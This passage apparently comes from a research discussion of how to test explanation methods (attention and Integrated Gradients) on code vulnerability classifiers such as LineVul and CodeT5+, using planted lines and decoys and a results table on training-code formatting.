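5. Compute attention and IG scores on the same new functions, and count how often each method ranks the planted line first and how often it ranks it above the decoy.

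In a function with 50 lines, a random ranking would put the planted line first 2% of the time. The decoy is a harder test than chance, because a method that favours declarations, long lines or unusual names would score the decoy as highly as the planted line. Step 2 replaces the labels, so errors in the old ones don't matter. Keeping both inserted lines within the first 510 tokens prevents them from being truncated. If a method fails this test, the failure can't be attributed to the classifier or the labels.

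An explanation method that finds a single-line shortcut might still miss subtler ones. A fuller test would also plant a shortcut in the indentation, one that needs two lines together, and one for which either of two lines is enough. IG's division of credit is most open to dispute in the last two cases.

Imgrund and colleagues came close to such a test for attention, without planting anything. Their three versions of LineVul learned from the same functions with different layouts, and the versions clearly relied on layout to different degrees. The same is true of their three versions of CodeT5+, a successor to CodeT5. Like Pintore and colleagues, they took attention from the first encoder layer. These are the results on the original test code:

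| Model | Training code | Balanced accuracy | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | Original | 93.1% | 40.3% | 62.4% | 69.1% |
| LineVul | Formatted | 83.6% | 39.8% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| LineVul | Tokenised | 65.2% | 41.4% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| CodeT5+ | Original | 94.6% | 38.7% | 64.6% | 71.8% |
| CodeT5+ | Formatted | 83.2% | 38.7% | 64.6% | 71.8% |
| CodeT5+ | Tokenised | 59.5% | 38.7% | 64.6% | 71.8% |
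| Random ranking | | | 26.9% | 46.9% | 57.7% |

Balanced accuracy changes by up to 35 points, while line-level accuracy hardly changes. All the models' line-level percentages are multiples of 1/181, which implies a test on 181 functions. LineVul's versions therefore differ by at most three functions in any column. CodeT5+ gets identical figures all three times.

Imgrund and colleagues take similar results on reformatted code to mean that CodeT5+ attends to the right parts of the code but misclassifies it. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes the first layer, so its attention weights are mostly left over from pre-training, before the model had seen any vulnerability labels. Those weights would then favour the same lines whatever the classifier had learned. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the rankings are identical. Scoring the same functions with the pre-trained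 model, before fine-tuning, would show whether the scores depend on the classifier at all.

If they don't, first-layer attention can't reveal a shortcut, however well it matches the labels. Attention from later layers might respond more strongly to training. Imgrund and colleagues didn't run IG on their models, but its scores would almost certainly differ across the three versions of LineVul, because they have to add up to each version's own change in output. Others could use the study's published code and data to measure whether the extra credit in the original version falls on the whitespace.
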